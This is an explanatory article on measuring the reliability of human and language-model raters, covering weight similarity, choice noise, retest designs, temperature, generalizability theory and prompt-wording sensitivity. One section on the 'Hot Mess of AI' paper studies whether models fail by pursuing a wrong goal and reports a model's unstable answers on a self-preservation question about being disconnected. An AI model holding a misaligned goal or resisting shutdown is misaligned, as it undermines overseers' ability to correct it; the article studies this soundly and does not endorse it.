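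Raters may follow a different policy if they judge the coded cues instead of the documents. In *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002), forty recruiters judged 60 résumés or short profiles drawn from them. With profiles, the cues explained more of the variance, the recruiters agreed with each other more, and they used the cues differently. A foundation that tested its model on coded profiles and its staff on whole files could therefore find a difference in weights that came from the format. Coding errors would add to the problem because they would blur the weights of the staff, who read the original documents, but not those of the model, which saw only the profiles.

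### Cosine and G

Once both raters have weights, there are two common ways to measure how similar they are. G, which correlates the two sets of predicted scores, depends on the cases as well as the weights. The *cosine* uses only the weights. It treats each rater's list of weights as an arrow and measures the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when the arrows are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If w_M and w_H are the two lists and K is the table of correlations between the cues, the formulas are:

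cosine = w_M·w_H / √[(w_M·w_M)(w_H·w_H)]

G = w_M·K·w_H / √[(w_M·K·w_M)(w_H·K·w_H)]

If the cues are uncorrelated, K drops out and the two measures are equal. The cosine is therefore the G the raters would have on cases whose cues varied independently.

False agreement shows up as a gap between G and the cosine. If the model uses only grades, the staff member uses only references, and the two cues have a correlation of 0.8, the weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. G is 0.8 for as long as the cues keep that correlation, because the model's predicted scores are the grades and hers are the references. G is the better guide to how well the two raters will agree on the present files, while a low cosine means that their agreement could fall if the files changed.

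The cosine can be low even when the model and the staff member reward the same thing. This can happen if the researcher records two nearly identical cues, such as this year's grades and last year's. A regression can hardly separate their effects, so it may by chance put most of the model's weight on one and most of the staff member's on the other. G will correctly be close to 1. A low cosine with a high G therefore needs checking, preferably with new cases in which the two cues differ.

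### Why yes-or-no choices mix weights with noise

With scores from 0 to 100, noise doesn't shift the raw weights in any particular direction. It scatters the scores around the rater's policy, which lowers R. Choices between two applicants don't show this scatter, so noise shrinks the estimated weights instead.

The standard model of choice, the *logit*, assumes that a rater gives each applicant a weighted total, adds some random noise, and picks the higher one. If the first applicant is ahead by d₁ on one cue and d₂ on another, the probability of choosing that applicant is:

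P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)/s)

where s is the scale of the noise. Doubling both weights has exactly the same effect on P as halving s, so no set of choices can separate them. The coefficients that a logit regression reports are w₁/s and w₂/s. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that this was not generally recognized in marketing research, where the model was already in wide use.

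In this example, two raters have the same true weights, 0.8 for need and 0.6 for grades, but one has twice as much noise as the other. In the last two rows of the table, each cue is either present or absent and the researcher pairs applicants at random.

| | Steadier rater (s = 0.5) | Noisier rater (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit coefficients | 1.6 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Ratio of the coefficients | 1.33 | 1.33 |
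| Chooses an applicant one unit ahead on need, all else equal | 83% | 69% |
| Average effect of need on being chosen | 30 points | 18 points |
| Average effect of grades on being chosen | 22 points | 14 points |

These average effects are the usual summary of a conjoint study, and each is called an *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that a profile is chosen when one attribute changes from a reference level to another, holding the other attributes fixed and then averaging over them. Studies based on the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare, also report it. The AMCE is easy to understand and doesn't require the logit to be correct. But someone who compared the two columns would conclude that the noisier rater cares less about both need and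 grades, even though the raters' priorities are identical.

Ratios of logit coefficients avoid the problem because s cancels out. The cosine also avoids it, because it ignores the overall size of the weights. (Ratios of AMCEs are close in this example, at 1.37 and 1.35, but not exact.) A single ratio becomes erratic when the weight in the denominator is near zero, which is a reason to prefer the cosine when there are many cues. Neither measure shows why one rater's s is larger. Like a low R, a large s may reflect cues that the researcher did not record, and only repeated choices can separate the effects of those cues from occasion noise.

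How much this matters depends on how noisy people's choices are, and in conjoint surveys they are very noisy. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results, but found that much of the variation in the answers was effectively random. Uncorrected estimates understate people's preferences and can make people look indifferent when they are not, according to *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, a guide to the projoint software, which corrects for this noise.

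Correcting for noise requires repeating only one question. In a simple version, every answer has the same probability τ of being the opposite of what the person prefers. Two answers to the same question then match with probability (1 − τ)² + τ², and the noise multiplies every AMCE by 1 − 2τ. If 75 percent of the repeated answers match, τ is about 0.15 and the multiplier is 0.71, so an observed effect of 18 points becomes about 25 after correction. The assumption is crude, since people presumably make more mistakes on close comparisons than on easy ones, but it is better than assuming no noise.

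The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models and people. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer six published conjoint studies in the role of the original respondents. The models' AMCEs often had the same sign as the human ones but were often the wrong size. In a study of global climate agreements, the models' effects had the same signs as the human effects and correlated strongly with them, but differed considerably in size. One would expect this from raters with similar weights and different amounts of noise, but a model that exaggerated a few attributes could also produce it. In four of the other studies, Hung and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. This changed the estimates much less than switching to another model did,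 so random word choice is unlikely to be the main reason the models' effects differed from each other.

### A ceiling for the cosine

Estimation errors make two raters look less alike than they are. If a rater with an R of 0.80 judges 50 files with ten uncorrelated cues, the squares of the true weights add up to 0.64, and the errors add about 0.09 to that total. Repeating the study with 50 new files would produce different errors, so the errors would lengthen both vectors of estimated weights without bringing their directions closer. The expected cosine between the two estimates is about 0.64/0.73, or 0.87, although both describe the same policy. With 25 files in each set, it would be 0.71.

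A cosine between a model's weights and a person's is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher knows how consistent each rater's fitted weights are. To measure this, the researcher can split a rater's cases at random into two halves, fit the weights to each half, and take the cosine between the two sets. Since each fit uses only half the cases, this figure understates the consistency of weights fitted to the full set and needs adjusting upwards. If the two raters had identical policies, the cosine between their weights would be roughly the square root of the product of their adjusted figures. For example, if the staff member's adjusted figure is 0.87 and the model has judged so many files that its own is nearly 1, identical policies would give a cosine of about 0.93. An observed cosine of 0.90 would then be weak evidence of any difference, while 0.50 would be strong evidence.

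Chen and colleagues' study shows how low such a ceiling can be. Their participants had a median of six conversations each. Across the whole group, people differed stably in how much they rewarded particular features, above all length. Yet when Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulations confirmed that six conversations per person would give a correlation about that low even if the differences were real. A model's weights could not have matched such estimates, however well the model had learned a person's policy.

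### Do people know their own weights?

Asking the staff member how much she values need would be far quicker than having her score 90 files. In Roose and Doherty's study of faculty salaries, 40 of the 42 judges also stated how much weight they gave to each piece of information. The researchers used these stated weights, and the weights captured from the judges' decisions, to predict salaries that the judges had assigned to profiles held back from the analysis. Doherty and colleagues report that the captured weights predicted better for all 40, but not by how much. Roose and Doherty never published this comparison.

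Part of the mismatch between the Dow Chemical negotiators' stated and captured weights may come from error in the captured weights, since each negotiator rated only 25 contracts. With four issues and an R of 0.80, the standard error of a weight would be about 0.13 even if the issues were uncorrelated, so a negotiator who knew their own weights perfectly would still have appeared somewhat mistaken.

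People do much better when they only have to recognize their policy. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty had 40 accounting students evaluate 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 attributes. Eleven of the students later looked through a table of all 40 students' weights, and seven picked out their own. Each had a one in 40 chance of doing so by guessing. Doherty and colleagues compare this to knowing one's own face, which is hard to describe but easy to find among photographs. In a second study, 35 of 77 people picked out their own weights.

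Beckstead is more skeptical because the tables showed a zero for every weight that was not statistically significant, and most students said they had used the zeros to find their own row. Whether a small weight became a zero depended partly on the student's consistency. If a student's policy explained 90 percent of the variance, a cue that accounted for 0.8 percent would be significant, but if it explained 50 percent, the cue had to account for 3.9 percent. A different significance threshold would have produced different zeros and perhaps fewer successes. The objection casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the finding, since a student could use the zeros only if she knew which attributes she had ignored.

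In a study of 32 doctors that Beckstead also discusses, Harries, Evans and Dennis found that the doctors identified every cue that had a significant weight in their prescribing decisions. Their only errors were to name other cues that had no detectable effect on those decisions. Some of these cues may have had real weights too small to detect with 100 cases.

Weights that people state directly sometimes predict their choices better than weights inferred from their judgments. Slaughter, Richard and Martin (2006), in *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, derived weights for 14 job attributes by one method or the other and used them to predict people's choices three weeks later. The stated weights were more accurate when the prediction rule let strengths make up for weaknesses, and the inferred weights were more accurate when it did not.

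How well people appear to know themselves also depends on how the researcher measures the cues. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship, on average, between how important people said a quality was and how much they rewarded the text measure meant to represent it. The relationship was clearly positive when they measured the quality by how other participants perceived the chatbot that wrote the answer. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. Their general ranking of the seven qualities did not predict this. The foundation would probably learn more by asking its staff member whether a long essay should earn extra points than by asking how much she values "quality".

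## How repeatable is a model's judgment, and does longer reasoning help?

Test-retest reliability, ρ, separates uncaptured policy from occasion noise, but is awkward to measure in people. A staff member who scores file 37 twice in a week may remember her first score, and after a year her standards may have changed. A model won't remember its earlier score if each request starts a new conversation, so the foundation can send it the same file a hundred times in an afternoon. The foundation still has to decide what to keep the same each time.

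### What counts as a retest

Researchers usually query a model through its API, which lets a program send requests directly, while most other people use a chat window. Researchers can retest a model by repeating the question through the same interface, switching to the other one, or waiting for a new version of the model.

| Retest | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again through the API | Wording, settings, model version | Random word choice, load on the server |
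| Same prompt in a fresh chat window | Wording, advertised model name | The same, plus hidden instructions and settings |
| API first, chat window second | Wording | Settings, hidden instructions, perhaps the exact model |
| Same prompt to a later version | Wording | The model itself |

The first design comes closest to measuring occasion noise alone. A later version of the model is better treated as a second rater, even if it has the same name. Asking again within one conversation is hardly a retest, because the model can read its first answer and copy it.

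*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares the designs of four earlier grading studies. Pack and colleagues had four models grade 119 English placement essays twice, at least 90 days apart. An interval that long can reveal drift, but the companies may have updated the models without notice between runs. Zhang and colleagues graded 31 essays in fresh chat sessions and found an intraclass correlation of 0.89 for ChatGPT 3.5. This measure resembles an ordinary correlation, but its strictest form also falls if the average score shifts between runs. Flodén repeated the grading immediately, and 40 to 45 percent of the chatbot's letter grades changed.

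The last two results may conflict less than they seem to. A one-point change in a score can turn a B into a C but barely affect a correlation across essays of very different quality. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* used fresh sessions one week apart to limit the effects of both chat history and version changes.

### Temperature, and why zero does not guarantee identical answers

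A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score, z, for every possible next token and then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is the *temperature*. A high temperature makes the token probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates probability on the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the model should in theory always produce the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

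Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions from a large Qwen model at temperature 0, it got 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 were identical.

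The effect does not appear every time. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that ran one prompt on a smaller Qwen model, first alone and then in four different batches. The output changed in only one of the batches, starting at the 58th token.

A rounding error can change which token a model chooses only when the two leading scores are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. Most of the answers that flip should therefore be borderline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern in Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3 percent of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Models that reason at length before answering have more chances of a near-tie,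 and one changed token early on can change everything after it. This may be why *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, at temperature 0, accuracy varied more across hardware setups for reasoning models than for other models.

### A steady answer can hide an even split

For measuring noise, the more serious problem with temperature 0 is that it can make a model look more settled than it is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 60 percent chance of answering "fund" for file 37 and a 40 percent chance of answering "reject". Two runs would then agree only 52 percent of the time. With the same scores inside the model, the probability of "fund" rises to 88 percent at temperature 0.2, and at 0 the model answers "fund" every time.

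In the three-way variance split, setting the temperature to 0 moves variance from occasion noise to uncaptured policy. The model then breaks each near-tie the same way on every run, and a researcher who sees only the repeated answers may mistake this consistency for a rule. To find out how strongly the model favors an answer, the foundation can sample each file many times at a temperature above zero or read the probabilities directly.

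Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, averaged the possible ratings of metaphors, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the ratings 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.037, 0.768 and 0.195. At temperature 0 it would answer 2. The weighted average is 2.158, which keeps some of the information that the single answer leaves out.

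This shortcut works less well for a model that reasons before answering. By the time it gives its verdict, the reasoning may have made one answer nearly certain, even though another run would have reached the opposite one. Only repeated runs can reveal this variation between chains of reasoning.

### Generalizability theory

With one model and one person, the foundation can estimate each rater's ρ and compare their policies. With a dozen models it needs a way to describe the whole panel. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement, does this by treating each score as a sum:

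score = overall mean + case + rater + rater × case + repeat

The case term is high for applications that everyone scores well. The rater term is severity, or how harshly a rater scores overall. The rater × case term, or *interaction*, is how much a particular rater consistently favours a particular application across occasions, after allowing for the case and rater terms. It includes the effect of raters giving different weights to need and grades. The repeat term is occasion noise, the variation in a rater's scores for the same application from one occasion to another.

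Estimating the variance of each term requires every rater to score every case at least twice. The spread among one rater's repeated scores of the same case gives the repeat variance. The researcher then averages each rater's scores for each case, puts the averages in a grid with a row for each case and a column for each rater, and subtracts the row and column effects. What remains is interaction plus the repeat noise that averaging did not remove. With only one score per cell, the researcher could not separate the two.

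Human panels rarely produce a complete grid, because few people will grade a thousand essays three times. Producing one with models costs a few hundred dollars.

### Twelve models grade 977 essays

Sunkavalli (2026) collected such a grid in August 2026 for *LLM Judges as Raters*. The essays were written in Portuguese as practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Evaluators on public correction websites had already scored them on five competencies, for a total between 0 and 1,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each scored all 977 essays three times at temperature 0.7, using the official five-part rubric. Sunkavalli had registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

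| Source of variance | Share of total | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Some essays get higher scores from every model |
| Model | 16.7% | Some models give higher scores to every essay |
| Model × essay | 14.3% | Particular models repeatedly favour particular essays |
| Repeat | 7.8% | The same model gives the same essay different scores |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | Essays on some topics get higher scores |
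| Model × topic | 1.0% | Particular models favour particular topics |

Repeat noise is the smallest of the four main shares. The underlying variances imply that two models picked at random would typically differ by about 139 points on an essay, and that roughly 80 percent of the expected squared difference would be stable. With severity removed, about two-thirds of the rest would still be stable. A foundation would therefore be wrong to blame randomness for most of the disagreement between two such models. The shares also imply that a typical model's ρ in this study was about 0.91, compared with an average of 0.78 in Zhu and colleagues' review of human policy-capturing studies, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

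The interaction comes partly from models using the scale differently, not only from different weights. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because an essay with an unusually high human score has probably benefited from some luck. Sunkavalli therefore checked it on four sets of English essays that two trained people had graded independently. The essays were sorted by one person's scores, and the models' scores were compared with the other's. The compression towards the middle was clear in two sets, absent in one and reversed in the last.

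#### Severity and correlation

On average, the models ranged from 30 points more generous than the human raters (Llama 3.3) to 189 points harsher (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet the correlations between the models' scores and the human scores were all between .47 and .56. Llama 3.3 was at .50 and Sonnet 4.6 at .53, so the two would have looked almost the same to anyone choosing by correlation.

On the English essays, the two trained people differed in average severity by about 1 percent of the scale, while the models differed by 15 to 33 percent. Eleven models will tend to show a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large. The correlations of around .5 are harder to interpret, because each Portuguese essay had only one human score and the reliability of those scores is unknown.

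#### Temperature and version

Some of the repeat noise came from the temperature setting. Rescoring 125 essays at temperature 0 removed between 38 and 100 percent of the noise, depending on the model. Only one model became fully deterministic, and about half of the repeat variance remained among the mid-priced and premium models. Average severity changed by no more than 9 points for any of the 11 models in this test.

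Switching to a newer version of a model made a much larger difference. The study compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the two differed in severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
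| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its results would have fallen by 133 points with no change in the pupils' writing. Rescoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so a hosted model may not be available for retesting.

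#### What averaging and calibration can fix

Generalizability theory also predicts how much repeated scoring will help. Sunkavalli calculated each model's *dependability* for an average of k runs:

φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + repeat variance / k)

Nine of the twelve models reached a φ of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But φ leaves out severity and the interaction, so a model can score close to 1 while misjudging every essay in its own way. Averaging three runs did not make the models match the standard of a second human grader. On the English essays, the best model's typical error was smaller than the gap between the two human graders in only one of the four sets.

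Calibration addresses severity by shifting the model's scores to match human scores. Sunkavalli fitted the correction to one sample of essays and tested it on other essays.

| Calibration | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the average offset, 10 essays | 167 |
| Subtract the average offset, 100 essays | 160 |
| Also adjust the spread, 100 essays | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores, 100 essays | 178 |

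Calibrating on ten essays provided most of the benefit, and the most elaborate method did worse than the simple ones because it overfitted the sample. The improvement matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before calibration. After calibration, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed another 16 percent. The remaining error combines the models' own preferences with any error in the human scores, and an offset can't remove either.

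#### The two null results

Sunkavalli had expected correcting for severity to change which models agreed best with the human scores. The test measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Sixteen pairs of models swapped places, but the largest change was 0.029, and chance alone could have produced changes of up to 0.107. The test could have missed effects smaller than that.

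Agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to the other expectation, that new versions would change in severity but agree with people as well as before. A school that tracked only kappa would have had some warning, but would not have known whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

### The API and the chat window

The metaphor study by Mangiaterra and colleagues shows how much the interface can affect measured reliability. In June 2025 they asked three GPT models to rate 687 Italian and English metaphors for qualities such as familiarity and how easily they bring an image to mind. Each model rated everything in two independent sessions. Through the API, the two sets of ratings correlated above .90 in every case, and mostly at .98 or .99. They also tested GPT-4o mini, but not the other two models, in the ChatGPT window, where the correlations ranged from .66 to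 .91.

They attribute the difference to the lack of control over settings such as temperature in the chat window. Their scoring method probably contributed too. The API ratings were the probability-weighted averages described above, and an average over several possible answers varies less than a single answer drawn from them. The .66 may fairly describe what a person using ChatGPT would have experienced, but it does not show that the model's underlying preferences were less stable.

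*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap on a wider range of tasks. The study asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question five times through the API and five times in fresh chat windows with memory switched off. Two API runs gave the same result (both right or both wrong) an average of 2.1 percentage points more often than two chat window runs. Changing the API's temperature, reasoning settings and hidden instructions did not reliably reproduce the chat window's behaviour. If its staff will use the chat window, the foundation should measure repeatability there.

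High reliability also limits how much of a model's disagreement with people can be due to its own noise. GPT-4o's ratings of how easily English metaphors evoke an image had a retest correlation of .97 but correlated at only .37 with human ratings. With a retest correlation that high, the model's occasion noise could have lowered its correlation with the human ratings by less than 2 percent. The rest of the disagreement must come from noise in the human ratings or from a stable difference between the model and people. The .37 is itself imprecise because it is based on only 50 metaphors.

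Newer graders can be just as repeatable. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 geometry exams four times, with an intraclass correlation of .991 between single runs. Each total combined 28 yes-or-no criteria, so an occasional changed verdict made little difference to the total. A changed verdict matters more when every criterion must be met, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns about its own grading of research submissions. If the verdict on each of ten criteria stays the same 98 percent of the time, all ten will stay the same only about 82 percent of the time.

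Individual scores can also change between runs while the average stays nearly the same. In *ListQA* (2026), a model rescored 9,045 answers from each of three other models five times at temperature 0.7. The overall averages moved by less than 0.002, but 10 to 14 percent of the answers did not get the same score every time. This variation is harmless when ranking models by their averages but could matter to an applicant being scored.

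### Bias, variance and longer reasoning

All of these results concern answers that a model gives fairly quickly or with its usual amount of reasoning. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how repeatability changes when models reason for longer. Their interest was in safety. An AI system that fails in the same way every time might be pursuing a wrong goal, whereas one that fails differently each time is a "hot mess". To tell the two apart, they split a model's error over repeated runs:

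error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose the model scores file 37 four times, giving it 68, 72, 76 and 80, and the target is the staff member's score of 58. The model's average is 74, so bias² is 16², or 256. The variance is 20, which brings the error to 276. Error-incoherence is therefore 20/276, or about 7 percent, so nearly all of the error comes from the model consistently scoring the file too high.

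Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as self-preservation. For multiple choice, they used a version of the formula for probabilities. For software, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. They collected at least 30 samples per question, which was enough for stable averages over many questions but not necessarily for any single one. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the worked examples before the question also varied between samples, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as occasion noise.

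On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every run. A researcher who had asked only once would have recorded an attitude that the model did not consistently express, although Hägele and colleagues chose this question as one of the most extreme cases.

#### Longer reasoning

Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median length. The longer half was markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

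They got a different result when they raised the models' reasoning budget. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So allowing a model more reasoning can help, but an unusually long chain of reasoning on a particular run is a warning sign. Both findings can be true if length is partly a symptom of the model not having settled on an answer.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a further explanation for the comparison within questions. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The longer half would then contain more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out. It may not matter much for the foundation, because reasoning length would still help it identify the files that need several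 runs.

#### Larger models

The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate overall. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

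The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that the abstract emphasized the exceptions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's senior authors, replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments and that greater capability did not consistently reduce incoherence. He also apologized for sloppy passages in the accompanying blog post, which the team revised.

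RobertM also objected to the measure itself, and this objection is more important for comparing raters. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the variance falls. If a better model cuts bias² from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, its error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though its answers have become more repeatable. RobertM added that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein agreed. Another member of the team suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a clearer name. When a model and a person disagree, the size of the variance is more useful than its share of the error.

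A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that randomness can be the best policy. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will soon lose. If a foundation decided to settle ties by lottery, a model that correctly followed that rule would give answers that looked like noise.

#### Averaging and the choice of target

Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples per science question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 answers at a time. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. For file 37, averaging four runs would reduce the variance from 20 to 5 but the error only from 276 to 261.

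That calculation takes the staff member's 58 as correct. If a colleague had scored the file 74 and the foundation used that as the target, the same four answers from the model would have no bias, and error-incoherence would rise from 7 to 100 percent. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, and they mostly used tasks with a well-defined target. For the open-ended safety questions, which had none, they measured only how much the answers varied.

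The formula treats the target as free of error, so when the target is a human score, "bias" includes both the model's stable difference from that person and the person's own noise.

### Repeated success in newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models in November 2026 on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four closely related versions. The researchers ran each task six times and estimated how often a model would get all four versions right on four runs each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

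The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single runs, but passed the 16-answer test for only 86 percent of the families on average. As Kelly and colleagues emphasize, a high single-run score can hide unreliability. The figures also suggest that the failures were far from random. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of success on each run would pass the test only about 61 percent of the time. The actual rate is much higher because the errors cluster on particular tasks, where the model fails often. Yet in every family these five models almost always succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the failures were not completely consistent.

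Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture, or the handwriting in a scholarship file, may reason at length from that mistake.

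## Does a change of wording reveal noise or a different policy?

A hundred runs of the same prompt on file 37 show how consistently the model answers one version of the question, but the foundation could have written the prompt in many other ways. It could have asked for a score out of 10 instead of 100, put the reference letter before the grades, or written "How deserving is this applicant?" instead of "Rate how deserving this applicant is." A rater with a settled view of the applicant should give much the same answer to every version.

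*Parallel forms* are differently worded or formatted versions of a question that are meant to ask the same thing. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) treats consistency across them as a kind of reliability that language models need in addition to test-retest reliability. Lin opens with an experiment in which Oh and Demberg gave models a series of moral dilemmas. When they relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the models' preferences reversed. Trivial changes like this could alter more than 70 percent of a model's answers.

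### Retests and rewordings side by side

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of reliability in the same models. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts, such as that the narrator, the other person or nobody was at fault. Each model judged the original posts three times. It then judged edited versions, and a smaller set of posts under changed instructions.

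| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs on the same post not unanimous | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Verdict changed after a trivial edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Verdict changed after retelling from another point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% |
| Verdict changed when the explanation came first | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Verdict changed when the instructions moved to the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |

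GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when the same prompt was repeated. But it changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system message, a separate block of text that sets up the conversation. A test that only repeated the original prompt would have made it look extremely reliable.

The 39 percent figure is probably too high for ordinary posts. It comes from 100 posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose so that four verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable.

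van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a story, had no more effect than the models' own noise. This is too generous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than the single comparison behind the second row. If a post wavers between two verdicts, noise alone would change the verdict in that comparison only a third to two-thirds as often as it would break the unanimity of three runs. For GPT-4.1 that is between 1.3 and 2.6 percent, well below the observed 7.3. For DeepSeek V3 the range is 4.5 to 8.9 percent, so noise could account for all of its changes.

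Retesting gives some warning, because in all four models the posts that received varying verdicts on repeated runs were also more likely to get a different verdict after an edit. The correlation was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, however. Models built to reason at length also changed about 19 percent of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

### Scatter, shifts and changed weights

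The sum that generalizability theory uses for a panel of raters also works for one model and several wordings:

score = overall mean + case + wording + case × wording + repeat

Like severity, the wording term shifts every file's score equally, so the foundation can subtract it. The case × wording term covers files that score higher under one wording than another for no apparent reason.

Suppose the variance between files is 160, the case × wording variance is 30 and the repeat variance is 10. If the foundation repeats one wording, the case × wording part of each file's score stays the same, so ρ is (160 + 30)/200, or 0.95. Across two different wordings, the correlation is 160/200, or 0.80. With only one wording, the three-way split of a rater's variance would count the difference of 0.15 as uncaptured policy, although it comes from how that prompt is worded.

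The remedy is to vary the wording instead of repeating it. Twenty runs of one wording reduce the error variance from 40 to 30.5, because they average out only the repeat noise. Running 20 wordings once each takes the same number of runs and reduces it to 2.

This works only if the quirks of different wordings are unrelated, so that they cancel. A preference for whichever option comes first would survive any number of paraphrases that kept the same order. To measure it, the foundation has to reverse the order. Suppose the model compares file 37 with file 52, and v is its preference for file 37 on the logit scale, while b is the advantage of being listed first:

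- with file 37 first, P(choose 37) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + b))
- with file 37 second, P(choose 37) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v − b))

If v is 0.8 and b is 1.2, the model chooses file 37 in 88 percent of runs when it comes first and 40 percent when it comes second. Converting these percentages back to the logit scale gives 2.0 and −0.4. Their average is v and half their difference is b, so without the order effect the model would choose file 37 about 69 percent of the time. At temperature 0 it would always choose whichever file came first. Repeated runs in either order would all agree, and comparing the two orders would show only that the order effect is stronger than the preference.

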